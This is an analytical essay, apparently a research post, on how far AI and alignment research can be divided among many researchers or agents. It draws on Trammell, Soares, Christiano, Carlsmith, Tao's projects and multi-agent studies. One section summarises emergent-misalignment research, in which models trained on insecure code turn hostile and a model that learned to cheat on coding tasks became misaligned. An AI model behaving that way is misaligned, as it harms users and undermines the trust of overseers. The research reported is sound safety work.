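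In the agenda with 60 researcher-months of work and an 18-month critical path, the exponent can fall as the team grows. Suppose the project takes as long as possible without researchers sitting idle when there is work they could do. Going from one researcher to two then shortens it from 60 months to 39, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.62. The exponent is 0.25 when going from five researchers to ten, and 0.14 from ten to twenty. Extrapolating from the smallest teams would therefore greatly overestimate how much a large team speeds up the project.

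Naam compares several curves of diminishing returns that all give the same gain from the first doubling of researchers. Suppose that going from 10 researchers to 20 makes progress 41% faster. Data on teams of those two sizes fit all three of the following curves equally well, but the curves diverge for larger teams. If every doubling multiplies speed by the same factor, as in a power law, 10,000 researchers will work about 32 times as fast as the original ten. If every doubling instead adds the same amount as the first did, they will work about five times as fast. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they will work 1.8 times as fast, and further recruits will add almost nothing.

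### Trammell's parallelization technology

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows researchers to divide work, carry out the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power at once. In his model, the scarcer of research labour and parallelization technology sets the amount of useful research effort. Adding researchers helps only up to the number that current tools can support. After that, progress depends on improving the tools, which is itself a research problem.

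He thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, research rarely reached the ceiling on parallel work, and historical data contain little information about it. A sudden surge of AI researchers might reach it. Suppose the company whose two AI researchers multiply 25-fold each year has tools that can support 1,000 today, and that this ceiling doubles each year. After two years it can use all 1,250 of its researchers. After three years it can use only 8,000 of its 31,250, and after four years it can use about 2% of its researchers.

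Trammell mainly asks whether automated AI research would lead to a technological singularity, which in these models means that progress accelerates without limit. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes a simulation in which fully automating software research, and 5% of the work in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. In Jones's equation with computing power held fixed, the loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the growing number of researchers then outweighs the growing difficulty.

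Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

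A simplified version of his argument shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, β is 0.4, and the ceiling is already limiting research. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the number that can work usefully may rise by less.

| Increase in the number who can work usefully | Time to the next doubling of efficiency |
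|---|---|
| 100% | 7% shorter |
| 87% | 3% shorter |
| 74% | unchanged |
| none | 32% longer |

In this example, a shortfall of about a quarter in the tools' rate of improvement is enough to stop progress from accelerating. If λ were much larger than β, progress could still accelerate with a larger shortfall. Growth data may be enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not the speed at which the ceiling rises.

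Ord identifies another limit, the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. He shows that progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round took at least a month, a hundred rounds would take more than eight years, however large the improvements were. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress, but the point also applies to ordinary research. Even if tools let any number of researchers work together, a project would still need time for each round of testing.

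### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

A company with more computing power could also use it to run copies faster, which avoids crowding, rather than only to run more of them. With an exponent of 0.5, 25 times as many researchers would make progress five times as fast, whereas the same researchers thinking 25 times as fast would make progress 25 times as fast, provided that their experiments, including slow training runs, sped up as much.

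Trammell mentions other ways automation could help. Each copy might acquire better judgement about which research to pursue, much faster than people do. AI researchers would presumably not leave to start rival companies, and developers might eventually train them to think less alike than people do, which would reduce duplication. Some of these changes would raise the ceiling, while others would speed up progress beneath it.

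Early evidence from one company shows no obvious ceiling. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI had accelerated AI research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this part. The finding is also compatible with Trammell's model, in which the ceiling has no effect until the number of AI researchers reaches it.

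Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), said that limits on parallel research could "delay, or even prevent" a singularity. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, concludes that they will not necessarily do either, and that the outcome depends on a quantity somebody should measure.

### How to measure crowding and the ceiling

Trammell proposes testing increasingly large groups of AI agents. The test could use NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train to a set standard as quickly as possible. Researchers could find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools and see how far that point moves, which would measure how fast parallelization technology can improve.

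The test compares the groups after a fixed period, so it would partly mix crowding with depletion. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same score would largely avoid this. Suppose 4 agents took 32 hours, 64 took 8 hours and 1,024 took 6 hours. The first increase in agents would imply an exponent of 0.5 and the second about 0.1, which would suggest that the group was close to its maximum speed. The experimenters would have to give every group enough computing power per agent, or a shortage could be mistaken for crowding. They would also need to repeat each run, since one lucky idea could make any group look efficient.

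Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT as well. If two changes each shorten training by 10% whether or not the other is present, different people could have found them at the same time. If the second helps only when the first is present, people probably had to discover them in order. A long chain of improvements that depend on one another would suggest that more researchers could not have saved much time.

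METR (2026) gives a partial history of the NanoGPT records, sorted by the kind of change behind them. The early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture, the next ones from changes to its attention mechanism and to how the training ran in parallel, and the later ones more from changes to the optimizer and low-level code. The variety suggests that separate teams could have worked on different parts at the same time. But the order may mean that the later changes depended on the earlier ones, or that people tried the most obvious ideas first. To find out, somebody would have to test the changes separately and in different combinations.

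Four of the records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In July, METR (2026) also used NanoGPT to illustrate a new measure of how well an agent does on optimization problems. This measure could provide a baseline for tests with larger groups.

An exponent measured on NanoGPT would apply most directly to work with a clear score that is quick to compute. Training a deception detector on a fixed set of examples is fairly similar to this kind of work. Deciding what counts as deception is much less similar, because a thousand agents would have no score for comparing their definitions.

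## Is alignment research short of time rather than people?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, argued in 2022 that much of alignment research is short of serial time, meaning the years that a line of thought needs however many people are available. If, for example, a thousand researchers could not settle a definition much faster than a few, hiring more of them would do little to meet a deadline.

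Soares was objecting to researchers who make AI more capable and justify it by the alignment progress they make along the way. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take at least 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which is too few for the four long pieces, even if that work completes all 900 divisible researcher-years.

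Before the model existed, Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that slower growth would probably improve the chance of friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI that is safe for humanity. As summarized in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another, while people building unsafe AI gain more from raw computing power. A faster economy would therefore favour unsafe AI. Yudkowsky put the odds at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety work contains such hard-to-divide problems.

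### What the toy model implies

Soares's model needs only 40 researchers to complete everything in 25 years. Four take the long pieces and the other 36 each finish five of the short ones, so a forty-first would save no time. Allowing for waste, Soares thinks it more realistic that the short pieces would occupy 1,800 people for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate, finishing the short pieces in 25 years would take 720 researchers rather than 36.

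The conclusion depends on the 25-year figure, which Soares assumed rather than measured. If the long pieces took ten years each, losing two of the 26 years would do no harm. He says his real view is more complicated and that 25 years seems fast to him for this kind of work.

The result also depends on AI arriving in year 26. In this model, losing two years changes the outcome only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, the long pieces have a 50% chance of being ready in time, or 46% if somebody brings AI forward by two years. Completing all the divisible work would justify that loss if this work otherwise had more than an 8% chance of being late. But no single project could complete all of it, and one that completed a tenth while bringing AI forward by the same two years would be much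 harder to justify.

A capability project may also take less time away from alignment research than it seems to. If building human-level AI has its own critical path, an advance off that path does not make human-level AI arrive sooner. Progress now can also replace progress that growing investment would have funded later. In that case, an advance that puts AI a year ahead today might bring human-level AI only six months closer.

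Soares did not think 26 years was likely, since his median estimate had AI arriving sooner. But he expects that if humanity solves alignment, it will probably be because AI arrived later than that median. On this view, the research time most worth protecting is in futures where AI arrives late.

### How long does a new way of thinking take?

Soares bases his case for long pieces of work on the history of mathematics and physics. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough from them to understand the problem and is young enough to replace the concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, five years will not be enough,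 however many people join.

The two examples support his claim about time more than his claim about solitude. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea linking gravity to acceleration in 1907 to his final equations in 1915. He relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, and his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, helped him use it. Once Einstein had explained the problem, others could move quickly. David Hilbert heard him lecture on it in the summer of 1915 and had nearly the same equations by November.

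Grothendieck wrote his main treatise with Jean Dieudonné, and members of his seminar worked out and wrote up large parts of the theory during the 1960s. One aim was to prove conjectures that André Weil had published in 1949. Pierre Deligne, a former student of Grothendieck's, published the last part of the proof in 1974, 25 years after the conjectures. The toy model also takes 25 years, but the work in between was more like Brooks's surgical team than a retreat to the mountains, because Grothendieck set the direction and many others built on it.

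Two famous successes cannot show how often a field needs new concepts, or how soon a larger group would have found them. Both successes also come from theory, which is probably harder to divide among researchers than engineering. Defenders of Soares's view reply that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. If so, alignment is at the stage Levin and Maas say nuclear physics was at in 1932, before there was a roadmap.

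### Several attempts at each long piece

Soares gives every long piece of work the same fixed length. In practice, nobody knows how long a conceptual problem will take, and this uncertainty makes extra people more useful.

Suppose each of his four pieces takes between 15 and 35 years, with every length equally likely, so the average is still 25 years. Several researchers can attempt the same piece independently. They don't speed each other up, but the piece is finished as soon as the quickest of them finishes. The table gives the chance that all four pieces are finished before AI arrives.

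| Attempts at each piece | Researchers | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 years | AI in 24 years | AI in 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 4% | 9% |
| 4 | 16 | 0% | 22% | 68% | 85% |
| 10 | 40 | 0% | 79% | 99% | 99.9% |

Sixteen researchers with 24 years do far better than four with 26, although every attempt is entirely serial. Adding people makes it more likely that someone finishes quickly, even though it doesn't shorten any one attempt. But if AI arrives within 15 years, no number of researchers is enough, and only a different kind of solution would help.

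These figures overstate the benefit of large groups because they assume that every attempt eventually succeeds and that the attempts are independent. Attempts that share an assumption, like the detectors trained on the same labels, are not independent. There may also be few people who can make an attempt that starts from a different idea.

### Christiano's view of a head start

Paul Christiano and Soares disagree about what happens to a head start. Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave his view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, four years before Soares proposed his model. He guessed that somebody who got a year ahead in 2018 would be 11 months ahead after five years and eight months ahead after ten, because other people would rediscover the same things in the meantime. He doubted that his current research could matter much if AI took 50 years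 to arrive.

In Soares's model, a researcher who starts a 25-year piece of work one year early finishes it one year early, because nobody who starts later can catch up. If Christiano's numbers are right, though, a larger field could quickly redo much of today's alignment work.

Christiano expected the field to grow as the problem became obvious. He thought perhaps two years would pass between AI having a very large effect on the economy and AI being able to do everything people do. During that time, many researchers would scramble to help, and developers would see many systems go wrong before any mistake was fatal. Soares also expects at most a handful of years between early human-level AI and the end of the time available. They largely agree about how much time there will be, but disagree about how much newcomers could do in it. Soares thinks newcomers would finish the work that can be divided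 among many people and still lack the concepts the problem requires.

Christiano still thought early work could complement what the newcomers would do later, for example by finding out how hard the problem is and preparing institutions to invest in solving it. He thought it would matter most if AI came surprisingly soon, because few people would have worked on alignment by then. He estimated about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and about a 35% chance within 20 years, but said he was very uncertain about both numbers.

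Christiano was also betting that difficult thinking can be divided. He sat on the board of Ought, a non-profit that was studying how to break a complex task into pieces simple enough that a hundred people might complete it without any of them fully understanding it. His proposal for supervising advanced AI depended on a similar division, with perhaps 20 copies of a slightly weaker system sharing the work of checking a stronger one. If hard conceptual problems divided in this way, Soares's 25-year pieces might take far less time. Christiano called it an open question whether the copies could check the stronger system, and said that Ought had a lot of work to do before anyone could tell whether its approach worked.

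Even so, he did not think engineering could replace conceptual work. He thought the most important part was working out whether a proposed method was sound, and he wanted teams to build systems and run experiments at the same time, so that each kind of work could expose problems in the other. He also took seriously a more optimistic view, common among machine learning researchers, that ordinary experience with AI systems will be enough to correct them. If that view is right, alignment may contain no 25-year pieces.

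### Do strong researchers speed one another up?

Soares's second argument for the importance of serial time is that strong alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that adding one does not speed up the others. Each capable newcomer tends to open a new direction instead of joining an existing one. A field like this can double in size without any of its agendas moving faster.

Christiano's remarks about MIRI in the 80,000 Hours interview fit this description fairly well. He said he would have chosen different problems even if he had worked on the same general kind of philosophical question as MIRI. But his own proposals depended on unsettled conceptual questions that MIRI's research might help to answer. He guessed MIRI was several times less effective at answering them than if it had aimed at them directly, though probably by a factor of less than five. On that estimate, ten MIRI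 researchers would have contributed about as much to those questions as two to four people working on them full-time.

The pattern has several possible explanations. The field is young and its researchers disagree about what the problem is, so they may start to work on the same agenda once one approach produces results that others want to use. The field's culture may also reward people more for founding an agenda than for improving somebody else's, which funders and employers could change. Or researchers may be sensibly trying different approaches because nobody knows which will work. Soares's own explanation is that the work is hard to share, but his observation alone is not enough to rule out the others.

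If spreading bets is the explanation, his two arguments partly conflict. A newcomer who starts a new direction does not speed up anyone else's work, but she adds another row of attempts like those in the table. Her work is wasted only if her direction has no chance of success, or if solving alignment requires finishing every existing direction and hers replaces none of them.

### Emergent misalignment

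A result published in February 2025 gives some evidence about whether alignment researchers build on one another's work when they can. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. They released their training data, so other groups could repeat the experiment.

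Turner, Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect more reliably by June, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by training models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine instead of insecure code. Their smallest model had half a billion parameters, so the effect took much less compute to study. In a companion paper, they found a pattern in one model's internal activity, and removing it suppressed the behaviour even in models they had trained on different data.

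Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* in the same month. They used sparse autoencoders, the method two groups had reached at nearly the same time in 2023, and found internal features that controlled the behaviour. Two teams had extended the February result in under four months, partly repeating each other's work.

A second line of work developed an idea from one of the original control experiments. Betley and colleagues had found that the model did not become hostile if the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. In October 2025 two groups, one of which included Tan, published papers on inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. In November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic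 reported that a model that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, continues the work on why a model trained on harmful advice about one subject tends to become harmful in general.

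This is a clear case of alignment researchers at different organisations extending one another's results, and each extension took months. It counts against the idea that the field's culture prevents people from joining a direction they did not start. It is weaker evidence against Soares, who already thinks observations of how present systems behave are easier to divide among researchers than theory is. The first paper offered a cheap experiment with a clear result, and none of the later papers had to replace the field's basic concepts. Some researchers also worked on several of these papers, so they were sometimes extending their own work.

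Some steps in the sequence also depended on earlier ones. Nobody could look for the internal cause of the behaviour until somebody had noticed the behaviour, and Anthropic tested the remedy nine months after the control experiment that suggested it. Having many interested teams probably shortened the waits between steps, but the dates don't show by how much.

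## Which alignment work can be split among many researchers?

Much alignment work is harder to share than the follow-up experiments on emergent misalignment. A research director can judge how well a task will divide by asking four questions:

- Can somebody specify the parts before the work begins?
- Can somebody check each part on its own?
- Can the group put the results together cheaply?
- If one part fails, can everybody else carry on as before?

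The more often the answer is yes, the more easily the work can be split among researchers. The table applies these tests to five kinds of alignment work. The answers are judgements, and the details of a project could change them.

| Task | Parts specified in advance | Each part checked alone | Results recombined cheaply | A failure leaves the rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing tests on many models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
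| Labelling a model's internal features | yes | mostly | mostly | yes, if the features are sound |
| Comparing training methods | one round at a time | yes, with repeated runs | partly | often not |
| Proving the lemmas of a planned proof | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Deciding what "aligned" should mean | no | no | no | no |

Running 30 existing tests on 20 models takes 600 runs, which a group can divide among all its members. Once they agree on the settings, their results can go straight into one table. If a tenth of the runs crash, the group still has 540 results, and somebody repeats the other 60. Designing the tests is harder to divide. In the invented agenda, nobody could start on the hard test until the group had defined deception.

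Labelling features divides almost as well. At 15 minutes each, the 4,000 or so features in Anthropic's 2023 study of sparse autoencoders would take one person about 1,000 hours, or fifty people 20 hours each. They could check a label by using it to predict which new passages activate the feature. But the work would be wasted if the features had little to do with how the model works, so it makes sense to test a few thoroughly before dividing up the rest.

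Ten groups could each train a model with a different method for reducing cheating, then score all ten models on the same tests. But a developer would probably want to combine the best methods, and methods that work well alone may interfere with each other. Ten methods can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. That is too many to test, so researchers have to use the results of each round to choose which combinations to test next.

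A lemma is an intermediate result that a longer proof relies on. If a proof needs ten lemmas, ten mathematicians can take one each. But if each lemma has an independent 90% chance of being true, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are. A single false lemma may force the group to change its plan, which may make some of the lemmas it has already proved useless.

Deciding what "aligned" should mean fails all four tests. Suppose one person asks whether an aligned assistant should follow instructions that harm the user's interests, and another asks when the developer may overrule the user. Each answer depends on the other, so two people working separately would probably reach incompatible answers.

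The time it takes to check work can also limit the size of a group. A senior researcher who does nothing but check juniors' work can keep up with ten of them if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, but only two if it takes half as long. This may be one reason alignment organisations told MATS Research that they were short of supervisors.

### Carlsmith's distinction

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a single numerical score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Most science has no such score, but experiments and formal proofs still help experts agree about which work is good. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this and calls it empirical alignment research.

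Carlsmith contrasts it with conceptual alignment research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how an AI system might become dangerous and judging an overall strategy for making one safe. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, because disagreements in philosophy, politics and predictions about the future tend to persist.

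Research counts as conceptual in his sense only if no test is available before people need the answer, so a question stops being conceptual if a test becomes available in time. Deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training to hide other aims, was once mostly a subject for theory. Researchers can now test parts of it because models have become more capable.

Carlsmith mainly asks which research AI systems could take over. Developers can train an AI system on any work they can evaluate, so he expects empirical research to be easier to automate than conceptual research. Automated empirical researchers could then improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can safely build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. But he assumes that making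 superintelligence safe will take much more conceptual work. He reports that some people think conceptual research is almost the only kind that matters, while others think it is almost irrelevant.

If Carlsmith is right about automation, Soares's claim that alignment is short of serial time matters less for work in the next few years than for later work. But a task that is easy to evaluate may still be hard to split among researchers.

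### Checking and dividing

Training a model, for example, is easy to check but hard to divide. Anyone with the right test can quickly measure the finished model's score. But training consists of many small updates, each starting from the result of the previous one. Engineers can spread the calculations for one update across thousands of chips, but they must run the updates in order.

A hundred people could label 10,000 conversations for deception in a few days by taking 100 each. But if Smith and colleagues are right, nobody could say with confidence which labels were correct. Having several people label each conversation would show where they disagreed, but not who was right.

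People can sometimes divide the checking as well. Carlsmith lists this among the ways to help people evaluate work they could not assess unaided, but he doubts that it will always be enough. He imagines a huge team, hired through an online marketplace for small jobs, trying to evaluate new research in string theory. He thinks the team would be poorly placed to judge it, even if somebody broke the evaluation into many small questions. The thought experiment illustrates the risk in Christiano's hope that a hundred people could complete a task none of them fully understands.

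Empirical programmes can also have long critical paths. The invented deception agenda is mostly empirical, and it still takes at least 17 months. Carlsmith gives an example that could take far longer. Ordinary pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, might turn out to produce models that secretly seek power. Researchers might then have to try many other forms of pre-training, and the experiments could soon need a great deal of computing power. If each experiment depended on the last, extra researchers would save little time.

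Some conceptual work can be shared. Once someone proposes a definition of "aligned", others can look for cases where it gives the wrong answer, compare it with similar ideas in law or philosophy, or try to state it mathematically. A counterexample is often much easier to check than to find. Suppose one person would need eight weeks to collect objections and four weeks to revise the definition. Eight critics could collect the objections in one week, reducing the total from twelve weeks to five. More critics could save at most another week, because one person still has to find a revision that answers all the objections together.

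### Mathematics in large groups

Mathematicians have tried to share theoretical work among many people, with the advantage that their questions usually have definite answers. In 2009 Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to work on a theorem together. Participants in Polymath projects work on one problem in public, using blogs and wikis. Moderators have to review the contributions and fit them together, and *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could not do this for a project with millions of parts.

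Their own project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, addressed a question that was easy to divide. It covered 4,694 simple laws that an operation such as addition might obey, including the commutative law, under which x + y always equals y + x. For each ordered pair of laws, participants had to determine whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second, which made 22,028,942 separate questions.

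More than fifty people took part, some of them without graduate training in mathematics. They had to submit their answers in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check a proof, so nobody had to take a stranger's proof on trust. Organisers posted tasks on a shared website, and software let only one person claim each task at a time, which prevented much accidental duplication. The project answered all the questions in about seven months, by 14 April 2025.

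Most of the questions turned out to be easy. A computer search through very small examples settled more than 13 million of them in 165 hours of processor time. Others followed logically from results already proved. If one law implies a second, and the second implies a third, nobody needs to prove separately that the first implies the third. Only 10,657 of the nearly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

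About two dozen of the false implications were much harder, and each needed its own delicate counterexample. The hardest took several months to settle and write up in Lean. How long the project took therefore depended largely on a tiny share of the questions, as Amdahl's law would suggest. But work on the easier questions helped with the difficult ones by giving participants a range of techniques. The answer to the hardest question combined several of these techniques, and more than one person contributed to its roughly 4,000 lines of Lean.

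A small group of organisers kept the work of creating tasks, reviewing code and making sure the basic definitions were right. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers to the head of a large laboratory and its senior researchers. They say the project had too few organisers at first, which slowed reviews and led to decisions that were hard to reverse. In one case, participants developed a piece of theory before realising that Lean's standard library already contained it.

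Bolan and colleagues attribute much of the project's success to a clear goal, parts that people could do independently, and questions of widely varying difficulty. A method that failed on a hard question could still settle many easier ones. They note that most mathematical projects involve a few very hard problems on which partial progress is difficult to turn into a result. The organisers chose this question because it suited this kind of project, so the project's success shows that some theory can be divided among many people, but provides little evidence about how much of mathematics can.

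Dividing the work so efficiently may also have had a drawback, because automated programs settled some questions before anyone had looked for a more enlightening proof. For one law, participants worked out a sophisticated theory and later found simple counterexamples that made it unnecessary for the project. If they had found the counterexamples first, they would not have found the theory. In alignment, where researchers are still looking for the right concepts, missing such a theory could matter more than finishing early.

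Tao expects more projects of this kind. Willison (2026) quotes a description of what Tao calls "big mathematics", in which large groups divide up complex problems, people do the creative parts, and AI systems do most of the technical work.

### Breaking alignment into subproblems

The UK's AI Security Institute is trying to break alignment into questions that researchers in other fields could work on. It starts with a promising agenda, sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system would be safe to use), and then looks for gaps in the argument. Its alignment team expects many of these gaps can be stated as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science.

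A safety case based on debate might need to show that an honest AI system can defend a true claim without an impractical amount of computation. It might also need evidence that people can judge the debates well and that training produces honest debaters. A computer scientist could work on the first question while psychologists and machine learning researchers worked on the others.

Combining their results could be difficult. If the computer scientist's proof assumed that judges make random mistakes, and the psychologists found that most judges make the same mistakes, the proof would remain valid but would no longer support the safety case. Somebody who understood the whole argument would have to notice the mismatch and decide what to change. Many of the subproblems also assume that debate works, and would lose much of their value if it didn't.

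The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs with other backers, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 alignment projects in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each on average. This shows that funders can find enough separate questions to occupy many groups, though not yet that the answers will fit together.

The work is also divided unevenly. UK AISI says many of its questions concern debate and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided), and it has not yet described other areas in as much detail. It also thinks automating alignment research may be feasible for some subproblems but run into obstacles on others. Choosing an agenda, sketching the safety case and finding its gaps are conceptual tasks, and a mistake in any of them could misdirect dozens of projects.

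### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 groups of results, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 groups.

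The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. Each result took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of OpenAI's public chatbot. The work was therefore easy to divide. Mathematicians had already stated the problems, experts can check most of the answers separately, and a failure on one problem didn't affect the attempts on others. With ten times as much computing power, OpenAI could have tried ten times as many problems at once, but no single agent would have finished sooner.

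A few of the results do depend on one another. Leech and colleagues point to a paper on whether any procedure can tell which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised another fourteen.

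OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, was closer to a test of many agents on one problem. The company said in September that its model had solved it in 88 hours, using a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. Measuring how much time the group saved would require a comparison with a single agent working on the same problem.

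Checking the October manuscripts will take much longer than producing them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says mathematicians will probably need years to establish exactly what the model has achieved. The article counts 127 problems with computer-checkable proofs. Leech and colleagues put the figure at 42%, or about 156 of the 372, possibly because OpenAI has been adding formal proofs since the release. They also say nobody has yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, a check that the organisers of Tao's project had to do themselves. If AI systems wrote 700 papers on what "aligned" should mean, researchers would have to read and debate them all, because Lean could not identify the good ones.

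## How much more do many AI agents achieve on one problem than a few?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and using each result to decide what to do next. Copies of an agent are easy to start, so researchers can give the same problem to one agent, to four and to thirty, and compare the results. Such experiments would be almost impossible with people. But adding agents usually changes other things too, which makes many of these comparisons hard to interpret.

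Suppose one agent works on a problem for ten hours. A developer could instead have ten agents work for one hour each, which costs about the same and takes a tenth of the time. She could also have all ten work for ten hours, which costs ten times as much. If those ten do better than the single agent, the reason may be the extra agents or the extra computing. A single agent running for 100 hours would have cost as much as the ten and might have done better still.

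### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In centralised teams, one agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents talked directly to one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct conversation between agents.

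The largest gain was on financial analysis, where centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher. Every team structure did worse than a single agent on a planning game, by at least 39%, and independent teams had the largest loss, scoring 70.0% lower. These changes are relative, so if a single agent solved 30% of the problems, a gain of 80.8% would raise that to 54% and a loss of 70% would cut it to 9%.

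The pattern fits the tests for dividing alignment work. Agents can look up a company's sales, costs and debts separately, and a coordinator can combine the figures. In a planning game, each move changes what is possible next, so an agent that has missed the latest move is planning from an outdated position. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas agents in a team have to summarise their work for one another, which uses part of the budget and loses detail.

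Mistakes can also spread through a team. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch some of them. Extra agents help more reliably on short questions, because they can vote on the answer and one agent's mistake doesn't affect the others.

Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Coordination still used part of the budget, but there was less left to gain. If the threshold stays near 45%, dividing a given task among agents will become less worthwhile as models improve.

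These results can help a developer decide how to use a fixed computing budget, but they don't show what she would gain from a larger one. Four agents sharing one budget get about a quarter of it each, and they might beat a single agent if each had the full amount. The scores also don't measure speed. A team that matches a single agent's score may finish much sooner, which matters when there is a deadline.

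In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system, using the same model and instructions each time. The number of tokens (word fragments) that the average agent read and wrote fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, so the researchers describe eight as roughly the most efficient size.

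But total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. If one agent uses a million tokens to build a shop and eight agents use 600,000 each, the average per agent falls by 40%, but the total rises to 4.8 million. The larger team would be worthwhile only if it built the shop faster or better, and token counts don't measure speed or quality.

The same researchers then tried an arrangement modelled on Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and combines their results. It was competitive with existing systems in quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. Brooks proposed the surgical team partly to save time, but with AI agents, waiting for the coordinator may cancel out the saving.

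The critical path better shows how much time a team can save. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a main agent that sends out several subagents to research a question and waits for all their reports. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and its four subagents take 5, 5, 6 and 20. The work adds up to 46 steps, but because the subagents work at the same time, the critical path is only 30, the main agent's 10 plus the slowest subagent's 20. Dividing 46 by 30 gives an apparent speed-up of 1.5. If the main agent sends a fifth subagent to repeat the 20-step search, the total rises to 66 and the apparent speed-up to 2.2, although the answer arrives no sooner.

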